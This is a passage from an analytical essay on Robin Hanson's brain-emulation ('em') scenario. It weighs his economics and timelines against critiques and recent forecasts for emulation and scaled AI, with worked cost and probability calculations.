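Hanson suggested that his figure was higher because he had asked only people with long experience. The 2016 answers partly support this, although only eight came from people with 20 years in their subfield. Veterans may have a better sense of how hard the problems are. But 67 percent of the 2016 respondents said that progress was accelerating, and if most of the progress was recent, veterans would also be averaging it with slower decades.

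Hanson's method uses only years and experts' estimates of how far their fields have come toward human-level ability. Unlike a scaling forecast, it has no inputs for computing power or data, so it doesn't show what would happen if companies suddenly spent a hundred times as much on training.

The method still makes a hidden assumption about computing power. The amount available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold in the 20 years that Hanson first asked about. If "the same rate of progress" includes the same growth in computing, then 372 more years would multiply it by 1,000^(372/20), or about 10⁵⁶. Cotra's evolution anchor, the most demanding of her six, is less than 10¹⁸ times GPT-3's training run, and a thousandfold increase every 20 years would cover that within 120 years. So either AI is far harder to produce than evolution suggests, or the experts' percentages will rise much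 faster towards the end. The second seems more likely, because a training budget that grows tenfold every decade is only a tenth of the way to its target ten years before reaching it.

Language is the clearest test so far. Claire Cardie told Hanson in 2013 that natural language processing had come 20 percent of the way to human ability in 20 years, and Henry Kautz put it at 10 percent in 2016. At a constant rate, the rest would take 80 years by Cardie's estimate and 180 by Kautz's. Few people who use a current language model would say it is still 80 years from human ability.

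Hanson has also measured the distance to strong AI in doublings of the world economy instead of years. Three centuries would be about 20 doublings at today's rate of one every 15 years. If ems arrived halfway, the remaining ten doublings would take ten months in an economy that doubled monthly. His scenario therefore requires AI to remain weak only until ems arrive. Within a year or two after that, ems may develop the AI that replaces them.

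Alexander objects that Hanson applied different standards to AI and emulation. Hanson set aside formal surveys of hundreds of AI researchers in favour of his own conversations. For emulation, he relied on a few enthusiastic futurists and, as far as Alexander can tell, didn't ask any neuroscientists when it might arrive. Hanson had also argued that more research funding wouldn't speed up AI very much, citing a study of crop yields and government spending on agricultural research. Alexander thinks the study is weak evidence about AI because much of AI's funding is private.

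Alexander adds that engineers have usually built new machines before they understood the biology. Cars don't have artificial muscles, and the Wright brothers' plane didn't flap its wings. He pointed out in 2016 that AI could already beat chess grandmasters while emulation researchers were struggling to make a simulated worm wriggle.

In his reply, Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson doesn't defend the order of arrival in any detail. He claims expertise on what would happen if cheap ems were the next big change, but less on how likely that is. This is a reasonable defense of the book, but the case for ems arriving first still depends on the survey. Another early review, Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016), also lists the difficulty of understanding human-level intelligence among the scenario's most uncertain assumptions.

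### What copying does to wages

A company that needs a thousand programmers today has to hire a thousand people. With ems, it could scan one outstanding programmer who agreed to it and make a thousand copies of her. Any rival could do the same with another programmer nearly as good. Copying software costs almost nothing, so employers would keep adding ems as long as an extra one earned more than its computer cost to run. Competition would push wages down until they barely covered the cost of the hardware.

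Human wages would fall too. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016), Hanson explains that people can keep their jobs alongside very different machines because each is better at some tasks. Ems are so similar to people that if they were better at some jobs, they would probably be better at nearly all of them. He expects people to retire all at once and live on their investments. Humans would collectively own everything at first, so as a group they would become very rich as the economy grew. Anyone who owned nothing and had no insurance could starve, so Hanson recommends arranging insurance or some form of sharing in advance.

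Hanson expects employers to copy only the best workers, so most ems would be copies of the few hundred most productive people. Many would be "spurs", short-lived copies that do a few hours' work and then end or retire. His example is an em plumber who remembers 20 years of working two hours a day. Every day, a thousand copies of him each did a two-hour job, and only one of them continued to the next day. He remembers a life of leisure, although ems like him spend about 99 percent of their running time at work.

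Ems could also run at different speeds, and a slower em needs less hardware. Alexander gives the example of an em that costs $100 a year to run at normal speed and has saved $10. At a thousandth of that speed, it would cost ten cents a year, which its savings would earn at 1 percent interest. The em could retire indefinitely, although it would experience only about a week every 20 years.

Hanson puts the typical working speed of ems at 1,000 times human speed. At that rate, a career of a hundred subjective years would last about five calendar weeks. A one-hour flight would feel like more than 40 days, so ems would have little interest in travelling between cities.

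### Could the economy double every month?

Hanson's growth argument begins with a limit on today's economy. Factories can produce machines quickly, but nobody can produce workers quickly. A standard textbook formula for output shows why this matters:

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, A is the level of technology, and a is capital's share of income, which economists often take to be about a third. With that share, doubling K alone raises output by about 26 percent, while doubling both K and L doubles it. Once factories can produce the hardware for ems, labour can grow as fast as capital, and the speed of growth depends on how fast factories can make more factories and computers.

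Published accounts give doubling times for the em economy ranging from a day to a year, because Hanson discusses a wide range. He uses one month for the rest of the book. One of his two arguments for that figure is based on how quickly machines could copy themselves. Some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took just as long, a printer could reproduce itself in about a week. If the other half took ten times as long, it would need about five weeks.

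His second argument extrapolates from earlier jumps in growth. He estimates that the economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people were foragers, every 1,000 years when they farmed, and every 15 years since industrialization. Growth therefore sped up 250-fold and then about 67-fold. Another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time to between three weeks and nearly three months. The book's range of one week to one month is somewhat faster than these rounded figures support. One month falls within both ranges, but two jumps are very little to extrapolate from.

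The economist Bryan Caplan, who debated the book with Hanson on Econlib (2016), had already called rapid doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He listed obstacles that could slow it down, including zoning laws, shortages of natural resources, and any essential task that ems do badly and have to leave to slow biological humans. Hanson replied that people could have said the same before farming or industry. He argued that such obstacles delay the start of a new era, and that the book is about what happens after they are overcome. Caplan answered that an economy doubling every month would have to overcome new obstacles faster and faster. He put the chance of monthly doubling at one in a million, even if ems existed.

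Caplan says in Econlib that the world economy will never double even in a year, whatever happens with AI. That seems far too confident, because an economy that can manufacture its workers is different enough from ours that past growth rates are weak evidence against faster growth. But he has a good point about how quickly obstacles would build up. Twelve monthly doublings would make the economy 4,096 times as large. If energy use grew at the same rate from today's roughly 20 terawatts, it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth after about 13 months. This isn't a strict limit, since output could grow faster than energy use as computers became more efficient, but it suggests that monthly doubling could not last much longer than the year or two that Hanson gives the whole era.

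This growth argument applies to any machine that can do human jobs and be made in a factory, whether or not it copies a person. Hanson has since made the same argument for human-level AI in general. If scaled AI came before emulations, much of the book's economics could still apply, including the falling wages and the sudden retirement of human workers.

### What an em would cost to run

If wages fall to the cost of hardware, that cost determines whether anyone would employ an em. A rough estimate from 2026 starts with the more detailed of the two human brain models that Zanichelli and colleagues considered, and adds the long-term changes in synapses that the model leaves out. It assumes efficient, event-driven software, which makes memory the main limit. Storing the synapses would take about 1 to 3.5 petabytes, and an H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so one em running at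 human speed would need roughly 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips. At $2 an hour per chip, an em on 20,000 of them would cost $40,000 an hour.

To match a worker who costs $20 an hour, the price would have to fall 2,000-fold, or by about eleven halvings:

log₂(40,000 / 20) ≈ 11

If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed in 2020, eleven halvings take about 27 years. This delay isn't a serious problem for Hanson's scenario, because chips would keep getting cheaper while researchers worked on the scans and cell models. An emulation finished in the 2050s could be cheap enough to employ almost immediately.

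The estimate depends on several untested assumptions. The figure of 20,000 chips relies on modellers being able to delete many of the weakest synapses without harming the em, which nobody has shown in a simulation of this kind. Without those deletions, an em would need 40,000 chips and cost $80,000 an hour, so the cost would have to halve one more time. The assumption about how much detail an em needs is weaker, and if an em has to include the proteins inside its neurons, the cost could rise by several orders of magnitude.

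Hanson's typical speed looks harder to reach. The simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, so at 1,000 times human speed the computer would have to finish each step in a tenth of a microsecond. A message between two chips takes about ten times as long. Adding chips wouldn't help, because they would still have to wait for each other's signals. On current hardware, an em could perhaps run at five times human speed. This would lower the cost of an hour's work to $8,000 and save two or three halvings, but a career would still last much longer than five weeks. Ems at Hanson's speeds would need a different kind of computer, with memory and processing much closer together.

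Competition from AI is a bigger problem, and cheaper chips don't solve it. Let c_em be the cost of an hour's work by an em, and c_AI the cost of the same work by an AI. Where both can do a job, the price of the work will settle near:

w = min(c_em, c_AI)

An em can find work only if its cost, c_em, is lower than the cost of having AI do the same work. Ems and AI models run on similar chips, so a fall in chip prices lowers both costs and leaves their ratio about the same. The 20,000 chips that run one em could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a large language model that needs 8 to 16 chips. If future models needed 100 chips each, the same hardware could still run 200 copies. In early 2026, a leading model could write a short memo of 2,000 words for a few cents, while an em that took three hours would cost $120,000.

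These comparisons assume that the AI can do the job as well as the em. In 2016 it usually couldn't, and an em able to do everything its original did would have been valuable even at a high price. Engineers might also find ways to make ems cheaper that don't help AI, such as training a smaller network to imitate an em's behaviour. Nobody knows how much this would save, and the resulting model would be closer to scaled AI than to the ems in Hanson's book.

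The scenario's weakest assumption is that AI will still be well behind when emulation works. If cheap AI can already do the work by then, ems may never dominate the economy. The scans and cell models may take a long time, but that would only postpone the age of em. The assumptions that the economy doubles every month and that ems run at 1,000 times human speed are also doubtful, but the scenario could survive without them, because ems could still dominate an economy that doubled every two years.

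### Would the workers still be human?

Hanson assumes that ems are opaque. An owner can copy an em, switch it off or change its speed, but mostly can't edit its mind. Ems therefore keep human psychology, so Hanson can use existing social science to predict how they would fall in love, form clans of copies and practise religion.

Caplan thinks employers would get obedient workers even without editing, by copying the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. In a reply that Hanson added to Overcoming Bias' *My Questions For Bryan*, he says this would make at least 90 percent of the book's details wrong. Hanson maintained that most of his predictions would survive Caplan's criticisms and challenged him to test this on five random pages. Caplan took up the challenge in Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions* and remained sceptical.

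Caplan and Hanson also disagreed about how employers would treat ems. Caplan argued that an em that can't quit could be driven to work by threats of pain, as Stalin's nuclear scientists worked in fear of execution. Employers would know exactly how much each copy could produce, so they could punish poor work accurately. Hanson answered that threats seem to help only with routine physical labour, and that fear of pain isn't what motivates the world's most productive people. Neither has evidence about workers who can be copied and restored from a backup. Caplan's example shows that skilled people can do creative work under threat, but not that they did it better than free scientists would have.

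Alexander expects employers to change the ems so much that they would soon be no more human than the rest of the machinery. Employers could give an em the equivalent of a stimulant in one part of the brain, without a drug's side effects on the body. They could also control its sense of reward so that it wanted to think only about its task. Experiments would be easy, because a company could try a change on thousands of copies and reload any that went wrong.

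Hanson replied that this underrates how useful ordinary human habits are. Workers who take breaks get more done, and a wandering mind can notice problems and opportunities that a focused one would miss. Love and friendship help people work together. He added that Alexander, who wrote long essays on top of a full-time job as a psychiatrist, was the sort of person that people in an em economy would want to copy, more or less unchanged.

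Hanson is probably right that the first ems would stay human, because their owners wouldn't know which parts of a mind they could safely remove. His argument is weaker for later ems. If one modified em did the same work with 10 percent less computing power, its copies could take over an industry, so companies would have a strong reason to keep looking for such changes. As they learned what each part of the brain was for, they would also learn how to build a mind without copying one. The assumptions that ems come before other strong AI and that they stay human therefore both depend on intelligence remaining hard to understand.

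People outside the em economy would have reason to care which kind of ems it contained. Hanson hopes that ems would leave retired humans alone, as workers today do pensioners, because both groups would rely on the same laws and property rights. Caplan replied in Econlib that even a 0.5 percent chance of expropriation in each em generation compounds to about 40 percent in one human year. That figure requires about a hundred em generations a year. If ems ran at 1,000 times human speed and a generation lasted 25 subjective years, there would be 40 generations a year and the chance would be about 18 percent, which is still alarming. Hanson didn't dispute the reasoning. He said he had offered "a reasonable hope", with no guarantee about what would happen after the first year or two.

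### What Hanson has said about language models

Hanson discussed language models in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news. He recalled that impressive demonstrations in 1983 had persuaded him to leave graduate school for AI research, because he thought human-level machines were near. He said that similar demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950 and that people had repeatedly misjudged how much remained to be done.

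Hanson preferred to watch how much the economy paid for AI. It paid far more for human labor than for machines, more for machines than for computers, and more for computers than for AI. AI's share had long been tiny and was rising very slowly. His median date for human-level AI was about 2150, and he was "pretty sure" that it wouldn't come within 30 years.

He counted ems as a kind of AI, so 2150 was his date for ems or other AI, whichever came first. He guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first. The two were much further apart in the book, where ems might take a century and other AI two to four centuries or longer. In a post about AI risk, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he wrote that the AI that would cause the next jump in growth might take the form of brain emulations, or of something more alien.

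AI's share of income is a sensible check on hype, but it gives late warning because businesses pay for a system only after it becomes useful, and they need time to reorganise around it. An AI that became able to do most jobs this year would have earned very little last year. Hanson told Klein in 2016 that the change to an em economy could take as little as five years, and advised people to prepare without waiting for clear signs. The same advice applies to AI from language models, and following it means preparing before AI's share of income rises.

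Hanson has since turned mainly to other subjects. Of the 12 posts on his blog between 18 September and 26 October 2026, ten were about culture or morality, one was about aliens, and one, *Don't Other AIs*, was about AI. He gave the date of 2150 when language models were far weaker, so he might give a different one now. Many other forecasters have since moved their dates for AI much earlier.

The table compares Hanson's scenario with scaled AI, meaning strong AI that companies reach by training larger models and improving their training.

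| | Em scenario | Scaled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Better brain scans and cell models, and cheaper computers | Larger training runs, more data and better training methods |
| Bottleneck | Measuring how living brains work, then the cost of running each em | Supply of chips and good data, and the discovery of better methods |
| Early warning | Emulated flies or mice that learn and remember as the original animals did | Models that complete longer and more varied jobs without help |
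| Kind of mind | A copy of a particular person, with human memories and motives | A mind formed by training, which may be very unlike a person's |

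## Which is expected first, and how would one affect the other?

Hanson's scenario requires human emulation to work before other AI can do the same jobs. Most forecasts now put AI first, by anywhere from a few years to most of a century. Progress in one field can also speed up the other, because AI already does much of the work of tracing neurons, and discoveries about how brains learn might help people build AI.

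### Dates for human emulation

Schons gives the most detailed recent timetable. He thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, within three to eight years for roughly $100 million. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, possibly until the end of the century.

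Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. It wouldn't have any particular person's memories, so it might have to learn a language and a profession after it was switched on, which would require working plasticity.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, gave similar estimates of three to eight years for flies and zebrafish and "a few decades" for humans. These estimates add little independent support, since one of the institute's researchers co-wrote the survey of the field that Schons led.

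Neuroscientists in general expect emulation much later. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024. They asked by what year each respondent would be 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that somebody had emulated at least one member of three species. The median answers were:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
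|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The typical neuroscientist surveyed expects an emulated worm at about the time Schons hopes for an emulated human. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because the survey question was about a copy whose behaviour nobody could tell apart from the original brain's, a stricter standard than a working generic human brain. Schons also argues that the worm is a poor yardstick because it is harder to record than some animals with far more neurons. Sandberg's 2014 model gives a median date of 2064 for human emulation, between the two forecasts.

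The survey had low response rates, with replies from only 12 percent of the memory specialists who received invitations and 7 percent of the computational neuroscience conference presenters who did. The date of 2125 is also imprecise, because the answer choices jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. But the respondents weren't dismissive of the idea, as only about a tenth of them put the chance of ever emulating a human below 10 percent.

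### Dates for AI

The AI Futures Project currently forecasts some of the earliest dates for strong AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that an AI company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

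These dates have moved quickly. In the spring, Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he still gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The biggest change in November was the doubling in Anthropic's pace that METR had reported. METR guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration was due to AI, which Lifland and colleagues translate into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4 percent even in their most aggressive forecast.

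Their model had just turned out to be much too slow, and the new dates depend heavily on a rough estimate for one company. METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere between 1.3-fold and threefold. The simpler extrapolations in the same update mostly put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so the conclusion doesn't rest entirely on that model.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a larger panel in spring 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at 90 percent or more of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming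 that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance of a date before 2039 and a 25 percent chance of one after 2065. The median for superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, was 2047.

The date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it leaves out the 20 percent chance that it doesn't. The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the chance conditional on arrival this century reaches 62.5 percent, somewhere between 2050 and 2065. Taken at face value, the panel's forecast and Schons's timetable would give emulation a real chance of coming first.

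That comparison is too generous to emulation. Schons's date is optimistic, while the panel's is a median. An early emulation would also fail the panel's cost test by a wide margin, since it would need thousands of chips to do one person's work. And forecasts like the panel's have tended to predict slower progress than actually occurred. Both the experts and the superforecasters expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would manage, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened in April. Before the survey closed in May, METR had measured three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

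In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found the same pattern over 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but we can't infer from 18 months of errors whether 2050 is wrong by five years or twenty.

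### Tracing neurons and fitting models

AI helps emulation most with proofreading, in which people correct the software's tracing of each neuron. The usual mistakes are splitting one neuron into pieces and joining separate neurons together. Schons reports that a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to check, while a mouse neuron, which has many more branches, can take 40 hours.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research foundation, estimated that a complete mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Google Research then released PATHFINDER, a tracing system with a neural network trained on thousands of human-checked neurons. When the system proposes joining two fragments, the network scores how plausible the resulting shape is. Google tested it on axons (the long output branches of neurons) in a sample of mouse cortex, where it reduced human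 proofreading about 80-fold. The saving for a whole brain is still a projection.

The total cost of a map is:

C = I + P / k

I is the cost of imaging, P is the original cost of proofreading, and k is the factor by which AI reduces P. At the midpoints of Wellcome's ranges, I is $250 million and P is $14 billion. Cutting the proofreading cost 80-fold lowers the total from $14.25 billion to $425 million, and making proofreading free would lower it only to $250 million. By these estimates, AI has already achieved most of the possible saving for the mouse, and the remaining cost is mainly for microscopes and tissue.

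AI would still have to cut proofreading costs much further for a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues put direct proofreading costs at around $400 per neuron. An 80-fold reduction would bring that to $5, or $430 billion for 86 billion neurons. Schons's budget of tens of billions therefore depends on almost complete automation, which he says many experts expect soon. It also depends on cheaper equipment, because he calculates that with today's microscopes and storage, a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion even if proofreading were automatic.

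*Autoproof* (2025) describes another attempt besides PATHFINDER, a system trained on corrections people had made by hand. Its developers added its proposed joins to an invertebrate's wiring diagram automatically. E11 Bio, a nonprofit, is trying to make the tracing itself easier by giving each neuron its own combination of protein "barcodes", which antibodies then stain in different colours. Better samples also help the software, since Zanichelli and colleagues name missing sections as a primary cause of the errors people have to fix.

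AI can also fit models to data. It might learn to infer neurons' activity from their structure, which would avoid having to record every neuron in a large brain. Schons calls this approach speculative and "surprisingly underexplored", and thinks studies costing tens of millions of dollars could show what data the approach would need.

### Fixing, expanding and imaging tissue

The physical work is harder to speed up, as a rough calculation from 2026 shows. A human brain contains about 1.2 million cubic millimetres of tissue. Preparing and imaging each cubic millimetre by expansion microscopy takes four or five days, mostly spent waiting for the gel to set and the stains to soak in.

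With the best current method for tracing neurons this way, one microscope images about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, so a whole brain would take roughly 900,000 microscope-years. Faster optics exist but aren't yet sharp enough for tracing. If engineers could combine them with the better tissue preparation, the job might shrink to 16,000 microscope-years and cost around $4 billion. A project could then finish in a year with 16,000 microscopes, or in three months with 64,000. Either way, the chemistry would take at least several weeks.

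Experiments on how synapses change also take time, because neurons grown in dishes need one to three months to mature. More funding would pay for more dishes but wouldn't make the cells grow faster. A project could instead simulate the molecules in a synapse. This currently costs perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement as the experiment, though AI could lower the cost by finding better algorithms.

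Some researchers think these estimates are far too pessimistic. At the Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop, Robert McIntyre of Nectome, who thought a human upload might be possible within five years, said that scanning every synapse could take a year and cost less than $100 million. Logan Collins of Washington University proposed imaging expanded tissue with powerful X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. He suggested that one beamline could image a whole human brain in about a year, although images good enough for tracing might take longer.

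If X-ray imaging worked at the necessary resolution, the calculation with thousands of microscopes would no longer apply. But McIntyre's five years end in 2028, and nobody has yet mapped even a mouse brain. The US National Institutes of Health has a programme to scan about a thirtieth of one by 2028 and to have the infrastructure to map a whole one by 2033.

### The delay after strong AI

Strong AI could take over the programming, design the experiments and manage the laboratories, but the same 2026 calculation suggests that it would still need about a year or more to emulate a human. It would have to learn the rules by which neurons change, test them on a mouse, and only then scan a person. Six months is possible if everything works the first time and somebody spends about $10 billion on equipment in advance. More than a year is more likely, because a team that failed to label an important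 molecule would have to start again with another brain.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected a longer delay in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that powerful AI would cure or prevent most mental illness within five to ten years, work he thought might otherwise take a century. He thought uploading would probably take longer than that, even though he was almost certain it was possible in principle. His view loosely fits the survey of neuroscientists, whose median date for emulating a human was also about a century away, but his reasons included social obstacles as well as technical ones.

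A year is better read as a minimum than as a forecast, since it assumes that somebody will want an emulation enough to pay for it immediately. Jacob Cannell, then at Vast.ai, told the Foresight Institute's workshop that to be used for labour, emulation would have to cost no more in total than AGI. Once cheaper AI exists, there is little reason to pay for emulations as workers. Cannell also mentioned people's wish to go on living. That motive would remain, but satisfying it requires copying a particular person, which is harder than building a generic brain.

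The two dates can be combined in a simple formula:

T_E = min(T₀, T_A + d)

Suppose that human brain emulation would arrive in 2065 without help from strong AI, and that strong AI arrives in 2028. If emulation follows strong AI by one year, it arrives in 2029, and if it follows by 15 years, it arrives in 2043. Somebody who expects strong AI soon should therefore expect emulation earlier than the neuroscientists do, but still after AI. Emulation comes first only if it would arrive without strong AI's help before strong AI does.

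Schons doubts that AI will shorten work on brain emulation as much as progress in AI might suggest. The pipeline has dozens of interdependent steps, and researchers learn many of them only through years of laboratory practice. His caution makes most sense for AI that assists people. An AI able to do nearly all intellectual work could learn many of these skills itself, but it would still have to wait for physical steps such as the setting of a gel.

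### Would brain research speed up AI?

Some people concerned about AI risk would like emulation to come sooner, because a faithful copy of a human would start out with human values. The Foresight Institute held its 2023 workshop partly to ask whether a concerted effort could produce emulation before dangerous AI arrived. Other people fear that the neuroscience behind emulation would speed up AI without making it safer. The institute reported no consensus on the question.

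The worry is that an AI company could benefit from a small part of brain emulation research. An emulation needs nearly every important mechanism in the brain, while an AI developer might need only one, such as a rule that lets a network learn from a handful of examples. Researchers will almost certainly understand some of these mechanisms years before they can emulate a whole human brain, and AI companies employ many people skilled at turning such ideas into products. If the emulation project then stalled, it would have helped AI without producing any human-like minds.

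The risk varies with the kind of research. A wiring diagram reveals little about how synapses learn, so mapping the brain probably helps AI developers less than a good theory of plasticity would. Leaving plasticity out would be safer in this respect, but the resulting emulation couldn't form lasting memories. If researchers fill gaps with machine learning, the trained parts may perform well without working the way a human brain does, and the resulting emulation would be more capable but less reliably human.

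So far, neuroscience seems to have helped AI only a little. The brain inspired the idea of an artificial neural network and, in part, the networks that first became good at recognising images. But transformers, scaling laws and backpropagation, the standard method of training networks, owe little to neuroscience. Amodei, who used to work in neuroscience, describes an idea that moved the other way, a computational mechanism that researchers found in artificial networks and others later discovered in the brains of mice. He suspects that the details of how individual neurons communicate won't matter for most interesting questions about how circuits compute.

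A back-of-the-envelope estimate gives a sense of scale. Suppose neuroscience contributes 3 percent of progress in AI, and $100 million of new emulation research adds 7 percent to one year's worldwide spending on the relevant neuroscience. The research then brings AI forward by:

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 ≈ 0.8 days

Both inputs are guesses, and averages like these can obscure the effect of a rare breakthrough. If neuroscience instead has a 20 percent chance each decade of a discovery that brings AI forward by five years, the expected gain from the whole field is one year per decade, or 10 percent. The $100 million would account for about two and a half days of that year.

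These sums suggest that a modest grant for brain mapping does little to speed up AI. They are much weaker evidence about a large project close to success, because no past project fits that description. The Allen Institute lists AI that learns more efficiently and uses less energy among the possible benefits of emulation. Other people worry about this same transfer of ideas.

### Koene's hedge

Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, argues that brain research is worth funding in case scaling fails. He starts from an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expected effective compute to grow more than 10¹⁰-fold during the 2020s. Much of that growth can't be repeated. Companies can move from million-dollar training runs to clusters costing $100 billion or even $1 trillion, but they can't spend much more than that. Engineers can redesign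 chips for AI only once, and most talented researchers will soon be working on algorithms. Aschenbrenner thought AGI might take a long time to arrive if the boom doesn't produce it.

The ceiling on spending shows why. Once training budgets can grow only as fast as an economy growing 2 percent a year, another tenfold increase takes:

ln 10 / ln 1.02 ≈ 116 years

Cheaper chips and better algorithms would still help, but progress would be much slower than it is now.

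Koene thinks that in this situation AI would need new ideas, which might well have to come from the brain. He wants researchers to study whole brains because different regions appear to use different algorithms, and human intelligence may depend on how these work together. He also wants them to model the actual circuits in a scanned brain, so they can follow a single thought from beginning to end and test what causes what.

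This hedge doesn't require a finished emulation, because a discovery about how brain regions cooperate could be applied directly to a trained model. That makes it more practical than waiting for a complete human emulation. But it works only if brain research can speed up AI, so anyone who accepts Koene's argument also has to take the worry about partial emulations seriously.

Brain emulation also has competitors as a hedge against scaling stalling. If larger training runs stopped helping, companies would try new network designs and training methods at the same time, and most of those would be cheaper to test than a brain would be to map. Koene wrote in 2024 that it would become clear within a few years whether scaling had stalled. Scaling hasn't stalled yet, and METR's estimates suggest that progress has accelerated. The case for the hedge is weaker than when he made it, though the period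 he was worried about begins in the 2030s.

### How much emulation adds to a forecast

A forecaster can add emulation to the chance of strong AI by a particular date with one line of arithmetic:

P = S + (1 − S) × E

P is the chance of strong AI by that date through either route. S is the chance of scaled AI by then, and E is the chance of a working human emulation by then if scaled AI has not arrived. Emulation therefore adds (1 − S) × E to P. The inputs below are illustrative.

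| | S = 95% | S = 80% | S = 50% | S = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E = 1% | 0.05 points | 0.2 points | 0.5 points | 0.7 points |
| E = 5% | 0.25 points | 1 point | 2.5 points | 3.5 points |
| E = 20% | 1 point | 4 points | 10 points | 14 points |

With E at 5 percent, a forecaster who gives scaled AI an 80 percent chance moves to 81 percent, and one who gives it a 30 percent chance moves to 33.5 percent. The second forecaster moves more because emulation adds to the forecast only in cases where scaled AI doesn't arrive, and that forecaster considers those cases more likely. For a date in the next few years, E is close to zero, so the sum hardly changes whatever S is.

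The formula measures only whether strong AI exists by the forecast date. If emulation arrives in 2045 and scaled AI in 2048, emulation adds probability to a forecast for 2046 but not to one for 2050, even though emulation came first.

Finding a value for E is harder than it looks, because the published dates for emulation don't assume that scaled AI has failed. Suppose that scaled AI has an 80 percent chance of arriving by some date. Suppose also that emulation has a 30 percent chance of arriving by then with strong AI's help, but only 5 percent without it. The overall chance of emulation is:

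0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 25%

A forecaster who used 25 percent for E would raise the forecast by five percentage points, but the correct increase is one point. Most of that 25 percent comes from futures in which AI built the emulation, and strong AI already exists in all of them.

E may be low for other reasons if AI stalls. A war or a financial crisis that ended large training runs would probably cut research budgets too, and a shortage of chips would make simulated brains more expensive. Emulation researchers would also have weaker tools for tracing neurons and fitting models. If scaled AI failed because intelligence depends on some poorly understood feature of the brain, a simple emulation might leave out the same feature.

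Other kinds of stall could raise E. Investors disappointed by trained models might put money into brain research, as Koene hopes, and even a small share of what companies now spend on AI would transform a field of fewer than 500 people. An international agreement to stop large training runs could have a similar effect if it did not restrict neuroscience. S would then fall for political reasons, without any new evidence that the brain is harder to emulate, and a forecast for the second half of the century might have to give emulation ten percentage points or more.
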